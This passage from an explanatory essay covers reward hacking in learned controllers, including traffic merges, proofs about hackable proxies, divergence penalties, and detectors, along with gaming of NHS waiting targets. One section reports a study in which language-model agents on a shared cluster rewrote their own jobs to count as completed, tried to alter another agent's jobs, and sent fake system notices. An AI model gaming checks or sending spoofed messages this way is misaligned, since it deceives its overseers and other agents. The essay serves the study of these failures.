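2.5 · (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 2.5 / 0.01 = 250

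The penalty for stranding a driver forever is at most equal to that for 250 seconds of immediate delay, so the controller earns more reward by stranding the driver if doing so immediately saves the other drivers more than 250 seconds in total. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 raises this limit to 2,500 seconds, but giving more weight to later rewards usually makes learning noisier.

Other terms in the reward can outweigh the delay penalty. In the reward that Cui and colleagues used, weights of 0.2 on time and 0.8 on shared speed would make lingering increase the reward whenever average speed exceeded a quarter of the maximum. Fuel is a more practical concern. Cambridge Systematics estimated that metering increased fuel use by 5.5 million gallons a year, so a designer might reasonably penalise it. Suppose the reward deducts 500 points for the fuel used on each trip and one point for each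 second of waiting or travel, and the trip takes 40 seconds. Letting a vehicle through then deducts 540 points. Keeping it out deducts one point per second until the simulation ends, so exclusion scores better for every vehicle due in the last nine minutes.

Real demand is not fixed either. *Estimation of Demand Response to Ramp Metering* (Zhang and Levinson, 2002) found that meters in the Twin Cities led people to postpone short non-work trips to unmetered times, while the shutdown led them to postpone long ones. Cambridge Systematics could not fully trace the traffic that left the freeways. Some drivers travelled earlier or later, and others may have given up their trips or used streets that the study did not monitor.

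If the charge stops when a driver gives up, the controller can increase its reward by making drivers give up. A driver who leaves the queue after two minutes adds 120 points to the charge, while one who waits and finishes after ten adds 600. Charging at least as much for an abandoned trip as for the delay it avoids would remove this advantage. For drivers who take another route, the charge has to continue until they reach their destination and include the delay they cause on the streets they use, so the simulation has to cover those streets.

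Even with a complete count, a linear delay penalty permits starvation. Little notes that his law holds whatever order a queue is served in, so the total doesn't show who waited. Holding one driver for ten minutes loses the controller 600 points, but if that saves 61 others ten seconds each, the controller has a net gain of ten points. *Balancing Efficiency and Equity of Ramp Meters* (Zhang and Levinson, 2005) describes minimising total travel time as the most efficient but "least equitable" way to run ramp meters. It proposes minimising weighted travel time instead, which under certain assumptions amounts to weighting ramp delay non-linearly.

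One way to do this is to make the penalty per second grow with the time a driver has already waited. A wait of w seconds then adds a penalty of about w²/2. The ten-minute wait adds 180,000 points and the 61 short waits add a total of about 3,050, so the controller would no longer impose the long wait to avoid the short ones. Separate totals for each ramp would also show whether one group of drivers was bearing most of the delay. Little's law applies to each group separately.

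The drivers who lose from metering may be a large and identifiable group. Levinson and Zhang (2006), in *Ramp meters on trial*, found that the Twin Cities meters helped long trips more than short ones. An earlier version of the paper reports that on Route 169 the meters helped trips of more than three exits and hurt shorter ones.

After the shutdown, Minnesota limited ramp waits to four minutes, according to streets.mn's *Ramp Meter at I-35W* (2014). Such a cap protects individual drivers, but it can force a meter to release vehicles just when the freeway is most congested. Cassidy and Rudjanakanoknad ran into this problem in their later tests, when long ramp queues made them relax the meter before the freeway queue had cleared.

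## Safeguards when the objective cannot be corrected

A delay penalty works only if designers can count every vehicle that is due and measure how long it waits. A city with no detectors on its side streets can't do this, and nobody has a formula for the well-being of a recommender system's users. In both cases, designers have to train the controller on a proxy they know is flawed, so most of their safeguards act on its behaviour rather than its reward.

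### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

The easiest solution would be a proxy that is incomplete but still safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The proxy is hackable if two of the available policies, π and π′, satisfy

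J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π′ to π then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no two policies satisfy this condition, the proxy is unhackable.

For example, a robot might be able to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the omitted kitchen is worth no more than either rewarded room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

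The robot has only eight possible combinations of rooms. A learned controller gives each action a probability, so it has infinitely many possible policies, which makes an unhackable proxy much harder to find. Suppose three policies have true returns of 10, 5 and 0, and proxy returns of 10, 8 and 0. Both rewards rank them in the same order. A fourth policy runs the best of the three in 65% of episodes and the worst in the rest, so its expected return is 6.5 under either reward. The true reward ranks this mixture above the middle policy, but the proxy ranks it below. A learner that moved from the mixture to the middle policy would gain 1.5 on the proxy and lose 1.5 on the true reward.

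Some mixture will cause this problem unless the middle policy's proxy return is exactly 5. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result for environments with finitely many situations and actions. Over the set of all policies, an unhackable proxy either ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same return. Restricting the set to policies that score near the proxy's maximum doesn't help, because it still contains a continuous range of policies.

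If the set of policies is finite, other unhackable proxies always exist. A city choosing among ten fixed signal plans could in principle use such a proxy, but training a network searches a continuous range of policies, so this guarantee does not apply.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition of unhackability "arguably too strict". It treats a negligible misranking the same as a disastrous one, and it counts policies that training would never reach. A hackable proxy therefore need not lead to hacking. But because nearly every proxy fails this test, designers cannot rely on it to decide which proxies are worth using.

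### A proxy that works for ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that a designer chooses a proxy by imagining typical behaviour and picking a quantity that tracks the true objective under that behaviour. Their definition therefore refers to a base policy, which at the merge imitates human-like driving. A reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A controller that beats human driving is not hacking, even if it misses some of the possible improvement.

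The safeguard limits how far the new policy's occupancy measure may move from that of the base policy. An occupancy measure, written μ, is the share of time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action, with later steps discounted. The chi-squared divergence measures the difference between two of them:

χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_base)² / μ_base

Dividing by μ_base makes the divergence large when the new policy often does something the base policy rarely does. If the base policy never does it, the divergence is infinite.

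Let J now stand for discounted average reward per step, and σ for the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. For any new policy with a finite divergence, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

(true J_new − true J_base) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ (proxy J_new − proxy J_base) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

The left side is the improvement in true reward, which the designer can't measure. The right side is the improvement in the proxy minus an allowance for error. If the right side is positive, the true reward has improved.

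The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then writes the proxy as r times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Its mean can change under a new policy, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change to √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any proxy gain beyond this limit must come from the true reward.

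Suppose r is 0.8, so √(1 − r²) is 0.6, and the base policy keeps a car stopped on the ramp 1% of the time. For a policy that does so 2% of the time, χ² is about 0.01 and the allowance is 0.06 standard deviations. For a policy that does so half the time, χ² is about 24 and the allowance is about 3 standard deviations, so a modest rise in average speed would not guarantee any improvement in the true objective.

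The same inequality shows that no policy can raise the proxy by more than √χ² standard deviations. The guarantee therefore requires a proxy gain of at least 60% of the maximum possible at that divergence when the correlation is 0.8, and at least 95% when it is 0.3.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective:

maximise proxy J_new − λ · √χ², with λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²)

The base policy has no divergence from itself, so a policy that maximises this objective must score at least as well as the base policy. By the theorem, its true reward is also at least as high, though an improvement is not certain. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, yet the bound never rises above zero.

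In practice, the designer can't calculate the occupancy measures of a neural network, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the new policy's situations and actions from those of the base policy. Its output estimates how many times more often the new policy produces each one, and the training software subtracts a penalty based on that estimate from the reward. Training alternates between the two networks, so the penalty is updated as the policy changes.

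### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

Developers of language models often use a simpler penalty that compares the probabilities two policies assign to each action in the same situation. For a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, this is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures. In traffic, the two comparisons can differ because each action also changes the situations the controller faces later.

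In an invented example, a human-like policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step of stopping its car on the ramp for good, and a new policy has a 1 in 100 chance. Over a 300-step episode, the new policy raises the chance of a stranded car from 3% to 95% and the share of time spent stopped from about 1.5% to 68%. But the two policies choose differently in only about 1 in 100 steps before the car stops, and never afterwards, because both leave a stopped car where it is. Without discounting, the chi-squared divergence between the policies is about 0.3 for the action choices and about 30 for the time spent moving or stopped.

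Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this weakness affects almost any penalty on action choices. Whatever the penalty's formula and scaling, there is an environment where some policy raises the penalised score but lowers the true reward. In their construction, a policy becomes slightly more likely to leave a good situation for a bad one from which it cannot return.

Developers usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which penalizes a policy less than the chi-squared divergence would for visiting a few very unusual situations. The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of how much more often the new policy does something, so an event that becomes 100 times as common contributes only about 4.6 per occurrence, compared with about 100 for the chi-squared divergence.

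### Results at the merge

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties at the merge where controllers trained to maximize average speed leave cars stranded on the ramp. The true reward is the negative of the vehicles' commute time, so values closer to zero are better. The table gives the median true reward across five training runs, in thousands, using the best strength found for each penalty.

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
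|---|---|
| Trained on average speed, no safeguard | −57.38 |
| Human-like base policy | −2.28 |
| Average speed, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 |
| Average speed, chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 |
| Average speed, KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 |
| Average speed, chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Without a safeguard, the true reward was about 25 times worse than under human-like driving. The best occupancy penalty prevented this and improved on human-like driving by 84% as much as training on the true reward did. Training on the true reward is therefore the better option for a designer who can write it down, and the penalty is a fallback for one who can't.

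Penalties on actions recovered 70% to 73%, so their theoretical weakness made little difference here. The version of the chi-squared occupancy penalty that compared only situations, ignoring actions, did much worse. It reached −2.18, barely better than the base policy. The theorem covers this version only if the rewards depend on the situation alone.

These figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength for each one by looking at the true reward. A designer who needs the safeguard doesn't have that information.

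### Whose behaviour the correlation describes

The theorem requires a positive correlation, which Laidlaw and colleagues found at this merge but Pan and colleagues did not. Laidlaw and colleagues sampled a policy that imitated human driving, whereas Pan and colleagues sampled at two stages of training, in the first 1% and at the highest proxy reward. The automated cars did not have to drive like humans at either stage.

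In the earlier example with 21 cars, stranding the ramp car raises both the mean speed and the mean journey time. So if a trained policy merges the ramp car in some runs and strands it in others, the runs with a higher mean speed also have a longer mean journey time.

The two studies also differ in that Pan and colleagues correlated total rewards over 30 whole runs, while Laidlaw and colleagues correlated rewards at individual steps. A designer who uses human driving as the base policy has to estimate r from it, and the estimate stops being informative once the controller drives very differently. The divergence penalty is meant to keep the controller from straying that far from human driving.

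### How strong the penalty should be

Estimating r still requires some information about the true reward. A designer could time a sample of ordinary journeys, or ask people to rate a sample of outcomes and train a network to predict the ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if, under the base policy, a learned proxy's mean squared error is at most a tenth of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.9.

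Without any estimate of r, the designer can set the strength λ to σ_proxy, the largest value the formula can give. Measuring σ_proxy requires only the proxy and the base policy. In the results below, each strength is a fraction of the σ_proxy that Laidlaw and colleagues used for the merge.

| Strength as a fraction of σ_proxy | Chi-squared penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|
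| 0.05 | −60.43 | −54.35 |
| 0.1 | −62.01 | −1.35 |
| 0.2 | −50.84 | −1.15 |
| 0.5 | −1.29 | −1.38 |
| 1 | −1.70 | −1.85 |

The cautious setting was safe with both penalties. With the occupancy penalty, it achieved about a third of the possible improvement over human-like driving. The best penalty strength was a fifth of the cautious one, a value the formula would give only if r were about 0.98. At half the best strength, the median was good, but the runs varied so widely that some must still have hacked the reward. At a quarter of the best strength, the full collapse returned.

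A penalty that is too weak does much more harm than one that is too strong, because it can leave drivers stranded rather than just reduce the improvement. A designer who tried several strengths and kept the controller with the highest average speed would probably choose a penalty that is too weak.

The best penalty strength may not carry over to another training set-up either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the search at the same merge with shorter training, larger batches and a base policy that imitated only a few demonstrations. Their best strength for the KL penalty on occupancy was 0.005, the highest they tried and fifty times Laidlaw and colleagues' best of 0.0001. Both teams used the true reward to find these values.

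### Poor base policies and useful new behaviour

Penalizing departures from a base policy also requires that policy to be good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that if the base policy is poor, a strong penalty keeps the controller poor and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy. There may be no intermediate strength that works well. The theorem guarantees only that the controller does at least as well as the base policy, which is little help if that policy already strands drivers.

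The penalty depends on how unusual a behaviour is, whether or not it helps anyone. Suppose human drivers open a long gap for merging traffic 0.1% of the time, and a controller could shorten everyone's journey by doing so 10% of the time. The chi-squared divergence would be nearly 10, the same as if the controller stopped on the ramp 10% of the time and human drivers did so 0.1% of the time. If human drivers never opened such gaps, the theorem would rule out the improvement. A designer could include examples of useful behaviour in the base policy, but only behaviour they had already thought of.

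An occupancy penalty is less effective against harmful behaviour that is common under the base policy. At the merge where Cui and colleagues found exclusion, human-driven traffic often backed up to the entrance, so crawling there was common. The penalty would have to respond to the clear road ahead of the crawling car. No experiment has tested whether an occupancy penalty prevents exclusion.

Liu and colleagues also object that the method trains against one fixed proxy. Many reward functions have the same correlation with that proxy, and a policy may do well on some and badly on others, so their own method trains for the worst of them. If the designer knows which features the true reward depends on, such as speed and waiting time, their method can use that knowledge to exclude implausible rewards. It then also shows which combination of features would be worst for the policy. In their experiments,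 their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty and was more stable across different correlations. But a controller trained for the worst case may perform less well than it could have if the true reward is not the worst one.

People can sometimes recognise a good outcome even if they can't write a formula for it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use such judgements to repair the proxy. At the merge, they begin each round by training a controller on the current reward, then run that controller and a reference policy 19 times each. A judge compares every controller run with every reference run, 361 pairs in total, and a network learns from these comparisons a correction to add to the proxy. Training then starts again with the corrected reward.

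Where the judge disagrees with the proxy, the method favours lowering the reward for the rejected run over raising it for the preferred one. This removes the incentive for the bad behaviour and leaves other options open, whereas raising the preferred run's reward would teach the controller to copy the reference policy, which may itself be poor. The reference policy serves only as a contrast, and in tests a random one worked about as well.

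The repaired rewards produced controllers that beat the reference policy in all four test environments, including the merge. Traffic was the only environment where the method never beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin. After two rounds there, a reward learned from judgements alone, without the speed proxy, did just as well. The judgements were simulated from the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with human judges. At a minute per pair, one round would take a person six hours.

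### Comparing a controller with a trusted one

A designer can inspect the finished controller instead of constraining training. In a test built by Pan and colleagues, a detector receives a trusted policy with acceptable performance and must decide whether another policy is problematic. For the traffic merge where mean velocity replaced commute time, they collected 23 policies from networks of different sizes. One of the researchers labelled 7 as problematic and 16 as acceptable according to their true reward, and the researchers left out ambiguous cases. The trusted policy was a network with one hidden layer of four units.

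The detectors ran each unknown policy five times. Every ten steps, the detectors compared the probabilities the policy gave to its possible actions with those the trusted policy would have given in the same situation. The suspicion score was either the average difference over a run or the gap between the largest and smallest differences.

Pan and colleagues report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector gets 100%, and guessing gives 50%. On the velocity case, the three detectors had AUROCs of 52.7%, 55.4% and 71.4%. The 7 problematic and 16 acceptable policies form 112 pairs, so the weakest detector ordered about 59 pairs correctly and the strongest about 80.

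The range-based detector did best here. When the proxy measured speed only near the merge, however, it fell to 57.1%, while the two detectors based on averages reached 74.6%. A designer without labelled examples of bad policies would not know which detector to trust.

Detection is difficult partly because a controller can differ from the trusted policy without causing harm. For example, a controller that merges more skilfully than a four-unit network also acts differently from it. The detectors compare only action choices, so they may also miss a small difference that leads to a long wait.

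Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector to the training objective, but warn that the policy would then learn to evade it. Retraining repeatedly until a controller passes the detector creates a milder form of the same problem. If the detector's AUROC is 71.4%, a problematic policy would not need many attempts to pass.

### Measures kept out of the reward

A true objective that is impractical to measure throughout training may still be feasible to check occasionally. Laidlaw and colleagues' controllers trained on about 10 million steps at the merge, and each step needed a reward. Timing a few hundred journeys after deployment would be enough to reveal that ramp drivers were taking ten minutes instead of one.

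Gilbert and colleagues propose Reward Reports, which include oversight metrics that operators track but the controller is not rewarded for. One of these metrics is the longest time any vehicle spends in the area. In the 21-car example, it would rise from 60 seconds to 600 within ten minutes if a controller stranded the ramp car. To cover drivers waiting outside the area, the metric would have to count time from each vehicle's scheduled entry.

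Because these measures don't affect the updates, training gives the controller no incentive to game them. This changes if the designers use them to choose between controllers. If they reject any controller that holds a vehicle for more than ten minutes, one that holds vehicles for nine and a half minutes will pass. Keeping a few measures out of both training and selection would leave an independent check.

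Monitoring detects harm only after drivers have experienced it, so it works best alongside a limit on what the controller can do and a way to switch back to the base policy. It also covers only the harms somebody thought to measure. Complaints can reveal others, such as the slowing of diesel vehicles in Gilbert and colleagues' fictional example. They are less likely to reveal exclusion, because a driver in a queue several streets away may not know that a controller on the freeway is causing it.

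## Comparable gaming in other controlled systems

At simulated merges, controllers raised average speed by keeping vehicles off the road or stranding a few. Controllers in other fields have more often exploited a metric that left out some harm, which calls for a different remedy. The closest match to a blocked road entrance comes from a system run by people. English hospitals reportedly left patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the clock on a waiting-time target would not start.

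### Epidemic control and political cost

Pan and colleagues trained controllers to set restrictions during a simulated COVID-19 epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The restrictions have five stages, and each day the controller raises, lowers or keeps the current stage. It receives test results but not the true number of infections. The proxy reward penalises infections and strict social distancing, while the true reward also penalises the political damage the restrictions cause.

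Larger networks tightened the rules earlier than smaller ones did. This improved the proxy by keeping both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But the rules were strict while hospitals still looked quiet, which Pan and colleagues argue could provoke unrest. As in the merge example, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size.

An invented example shows why early restrictions score so well. Suppose restrictions range from stage 0 to stage 4, and a government can impose either stage 4 for ten days after the first few cases or stage 3 for thirty days once hospitals start to fill. The early lockdown totals 40 stage-days and the late one 90. If the early lockdown also prevents more infections, it is better for both health and the economy, and its only disadvantage is political.

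The controller left no one out of the count, and it could not lower the number of known cases by testing fewer people because it controlled only the restrictions. It served two of the designers' three aims at the expense of the third, and someone who cares little about political cost might prefer its policy. However, political cost can also affect health, because a real population might stop complying with rules it considered unjustified. In the simulator, the stage of restrictions directly affects how people behave.

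### Insulin dosing with the objectives reversed

Two studies used the same simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes but treated different objectives as the true one. Every five minutes, the controller receives the patient's blood sugar readings and insulin doses from the previous four hours and chooses the next dose.

Pan and colleagues use a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar as the proxy, and a low expected cost of treatment as the true objective. This objective reflects the view of a patient with little money, who would choose the cheapest treatment over the safest. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, so their treatment cost more overall, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin.

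At those prices, preventing one hospital visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units (1,350/0.32). A treatment that uses ten extra units a day therefore has to prevent at least one visit every 14 months to pay for itself. Even this true objective ignores the patient's suffering, because it values a medical emergency only at the price of the hospital visit.

Laidlaw and colleagues treat the patient's health as the true objective and use a proxy that prioritises reducing the cost of insulin. Maximising that proxy made the true reward about eight times worse than under the base policy.

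The two studies are consistent, because in both the controller neglected something that the proxy omitted or weighted too lightly. Pan and colleagues' controller protected the patient's health but made treatment too expensive for that patient, while Laidlaw and colleagues' controller saved money by harming the patient. Each simulation has only one patient, so the controller could not exclude or strand anyone.

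Laidlaw and colleagues also tested their penalties for departing from a base policy on this problem and on the epidemic. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Epidemic control | Insulin dosing (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy, no safeguard | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Base policy | −12.26 | −72.6 |
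| KL penalty on actions | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Penalties on actions worked well at the merge, but here they only prevented the collapse. With insulin, both penalties left the median patient slightly worse off than the base policy did. In the epidemic, the KL penalty did better than the base policy by 0.06, which is no more than the variation between training runs, and Laidlaw and colleagues count it as no improvement.

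Small changes in insulin doses can add up, as they do in the actions of the car that stops on the ramp. Suppose a policy gives slightly less insulin at each decision, each smaller dose leaves blood sugar 1 milligram per decilitre higher than otherwise, and nothing corrects the drift. After 96 decisions over eight hours, blood sugar is 96 milligrams per decilitre higher. That is enough to move a patient from a healthy level to an unhealthy one, but only the occupancy penalty responds to the rise.

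For insulin control, the best occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. For epidemic control, the best version compared only situations, not actions, and scored −10.24. It achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement, perhaps because good epidemic control requires behaviour very different from the base policy's.

### A plane that stopped flying

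In the Atari game Riverraid, a plane flies over a river and earns points by destroying enemies and passing checkpoints. Pan and colleagues replaced the game score with a reward for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. This reward mostly didn't conflict with the score, though they had expected it to. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their scores rose even though they shot less.

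Some agents found a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the simulation keeps running. A stationary plane doesn't crash or need to shoot, so it earns a high reward. Pan and colleagues do not report how many agents did this.

A bug in the simulator let the plane stop in mid-air, which the game does not normally allow. Under the game's usual rules, surviving without shooting requires skilful flying. But the choice of reward also mattered, because a plane rewarded for passing checkpoints would have gained nothing by stopping, just as a car in simulated city driving gained no route-completion reward by waiting at a green light.

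A controller can also exploit a misleading measurement when the simulator works as intended. Laidlaw and colleagues used a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy reward is higher when the robot stands in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes look watered from there. Training on this proxy lowered the true reward from 5.86 under the base policy to 2.35. Adding the best occupancy penalty raised it to 9.17, slightly more than the 8.54 from training on the true reward itself.

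### Altered jobs on a shared cluster

Language-model agents sometimes tamper with their work even when they have no score to maximise. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied whether AI models make sacrifices to help one another. In one test, two agents share two graphics processors on a cluster run by Slurm, a job scheduler. The first agent already has in the queue six jobs of about 18 minutes each, which will finish about a minute before the session ends. The second has six jobs of about three minutes each behind them, and can't complete any unless the first agent gives up a place.

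The researchers tested every pairing of five models 20 times, for a total of 500 runs and 1,000 agents. They prompted the agents to act as the situation called for, without asking them to compete, share or complete as many jobs as possible.

Cassel and colleagues counted two kinds of behaviour as reward hacking. One was an agent tampering with its own jobs, for example by rewriting their code, removing their request for a graphics processor or running them outside Slurm. The other was trying to change the other agent's jobs or sending it messages disguised as system notices. The researchers identified these attempts from the agents' commands, submitted jobs and messages.

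Gemini 3.1 Pro made 222 of the 273 attempts found. It tried at least once in 61% of its runs as the second agent and in 18% as the first. The other models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3) each tried at least once in at most 11% of their runs in either role. Every model tried more often as the second agent, which could not complete anything if it waited its turn.

Most of the attempts failed. Slurm's permissions blocked all 153 attempts to cancel or change the other agent's jobs. The 41 attempts to run a job outside Slurm produced no results because the data were available only on the cluster's processors. Slurm rejected all six scripts that requested no graphics processor. Gemini sent ten fake system messages telling the other agent to cancel its jobs, but the recipients generally recognised them as fake. If these categories do not overlap, the other 63 attempts were edits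 to the agents' own code, settings or scripts. Slurm did not prevent these edits, and agents submitted some of the altered jobs.

An altered job can count as completed without doing its work. Suppose the second agent rewrites its three-minute jobs so that each stops after 20 seconds, before finishing its work. Ignoring start-up time, all six would fit on the two processors in the last minute of the session, and the number of completed jobs would rise from zero to six.

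Cassel and colleagues therefore checked the counts in two ways. For each job the second agent completed, they checked whether the first agent had freed a place for it. Any completion they couldn't explain this way made the run invalid, so the check could reveal tricks nobody had anticipated. They also compared the first agent's completed jobs with a separate record of the scheduler, taken about every four seconds.

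Of the 500 runs, 46 failed a check. Gemini was the first agent in 18 of these, Kimi in 11, and each of the other models in five or six. The study does not report how many extra completions the altered jobs produced. Some of the 46 runs may instead have had counts that were too low, since the second check was also designed to catch failures of the measuring script. Removing the invalid runs protected the main results from false counts but made comparisons between models less reliable, because some models lost more runs than others.

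The agents altered jobs to exploit the difference between a job that has ended and one that has done its work. They did not exclude jobs from the count or sacrifice a few to help the rest. The study is weaker evidence about training than the merge experiments are, because the agents had no reward in this environment and did not learn from repeated attempts at it. Their behaviour shows a tendency they already had.

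### Patients kept in ambulances

In the early 2000s, the British government told hospitals in England to admit, transfer or discharge emergency patients within four hours. According to Bevan and Hood's *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006), hospitals had to meet this limit for 90% of patients from March 2003 and 98% from January 2005. From 2001, the government also published annual ratings of hospital trusts, the organisations that run the hospitals. Chief executives of trusts that missed key targets risked losing their jobs.

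*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how hospitals responded to a government target for seeing patients within four hours. Some brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Some kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances until the hospital was confident of seeing them within four hours. If the clock started only when the patient came inside, the wait in the ambulance did not count.

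This is the same kind of exclusion as at the road entrance. The wait can also harm people who are not in the queue, because an ambulance waiting outside a hospital can't answer another call.

The effect depends on when timing starts. Suppose an ambulance arrives at noon, the crew hands over the patient at 13:30, and the patient leaves the emergency department at 17:00.

| When the clock starts | Recorded time | Meets the target? |
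|---|---|---|
| At handover | 3 h 30 min | Yes |
| 15 minutes after the ambulance arrives | 4 h 45 min | No |
| When the ambulance arrives | 5 h | No |

The government was already using the middle rule by the end of 2002. That December, the health minister David Lammy told Parliament that patients still in an ambulance after 15 minutes counted as having arrived (Hansard, 2002). A hospital that followed this rule could hide at most 15 minutes of waiting.

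Bevan and Hood cite a 2003 report on the ambulance queues by the Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected the health service. As a minister explained in Hansard (2003), that report drew on earlier inspections of ambulance trusts, so the inspectors may have seen the queues before the 15-minute rule took effect. Or some hospitals may have ignored the rule or recorded arrival times badly. Bevan was close to the evidence because he directed the Commission's office for information on healthcare performance until September 2003.

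### How common the practice was

Nobody knows how many hospitals kept patients outside to meet the target. Bevan and Hood write that, in the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their targets, but those figures appear to refer to other kinds of gaming. Auditors found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three of 41 trusts, or 7%, and inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had altered their response times.

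The government asked ambulance services to report handovers that took 15 minutes or more. But in April 2003 Lammy told Parliament that the data were incomplete, inconsistent and of poor quality, and declined to publish them (Hansard, 2003). In 2012, during a partisan argument, another minister claimed that ambulances had circled hospitals under the previous government to protect the four-hour target, but gave no figures (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2012).

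Long queues don't prove gaming either, because a full emergency department can't take more patients. Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance handover delays* reports that 41% of ambulance arrivals were delayed in one week of the winter of 2022–23, long after the 15-minute rule had removed most of the incentive to keep patients outside. To show gaming, inspectors would need evidence that a hospital had room for the patients it left outside, or that handovers became slower when the target began to matter.

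The gaming does not mean that the target failed. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004. The National Audit Office (2004) found a "significant and sustained improvement" in waiting times and attributed it largely to better working practices and local investment. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96% of patients spent no more than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported this. The survey does not show how much of the gap came from gaming, poor records or mistaken memories.

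Other health targets more clearly harmed patients whom the targets did not cover. An eye department in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Bevan and Hood cite an estimate that at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Family doctors had a target of offering appointments within two working days, and many practices met it by refusing to book further ahead. In one survey, 30% of patients said they could not book three or more working days in advance.

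### Later changes to the clock

NHS England's *AE Attendances Emergency Definitions* (2019) still use the 15-minute rule, which starts the clock at handover or 15 minutes after the ambulance arrives, whichever is earlier. The health service now measures handover delays separately. In NHS England's *Urgent and emergency care winter incentive*, the handover clock starts even if the ambulance has to queue for the unloading bay. Ambulance services can also use a geofence, a virtual boundary that records when a vehicle reaches the hospital, so the measurement no longer depends only on the crew pressing a button.

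A separate measure of very long waits had a larger gap. It counted patients who waited 12 hours or more after a doctor decided to admit them, a decision that could come hours after they arrived. The *12 Hour Performance Briefing 2022* (2022) reports that in 2020–21, 21 times as many patients waited 12 hours from arrival as from the decision to admit. NHS England then agreed to count from arrival. Under the old measure, a late decision would have made a long wait look shorter, but the difference does not show that doctors delayed their decisions to improve the figures.

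### Where an arrival clock helps

Starting the clock when people arrive removes the benefit of making them wait outside, but it can't correct a reward that omits political damage or a simulator that lets a plane stop in mid-air.

| Case | What improved the score | Would an arrival clock help? | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic control | Political cost missing from the reward | No | Include that cost |
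| Insulin dosing | Treatment cost or health neglected | No | Weigh both in the reward |
| Riverraid | Bug that stops the plane | No | Fix the bug and reward progress |
| Altered cluster jobs | Ended jobs counted as completed work | No | Check the jobs' results |
| Ambulance queues | Waiting outside not counted | Yes | Same |
| Eye appointments | Follow-up patients not counted | Only if the target covers them | Count all patients |

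Even with an arrival clock, a hospital can neglect some of the patients it counts. Once a patient has waited more than four hours, the hospital has missed the target for that patient, and another six hours of waiting won't change the percentage. A manager who cares only about the target would treat a patient who has waited three hours and 50 minutes before an equally ill one who has waited five hours. This is stranding, and a penalty for every minute of waiting would discourage it.

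Bevan and Hood suggest making it harder for managers to predict how the government will assess them. This would work less well in training a learned controller. If each training episode used a metric chosen at random, and the controller could not tell which one, it would learn to maximise a weighted average of the metrics, including any flaw they shared. Bevan and Hood's other proposal, independent audits of the data, transfers more easily. A separate check of completed jobs exposed false counts on the cluster, and a record of when each vehicle was due would expose a queue outside a simulated road.

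A clock that starts at arrival also leaves out the time patients spend waiting for an ambulance. If a hospital delays one crew for an hour, a patient at home may wait longer for help. Starting the clock at the emergency call would include this wait, although the hospital controls only part of it.
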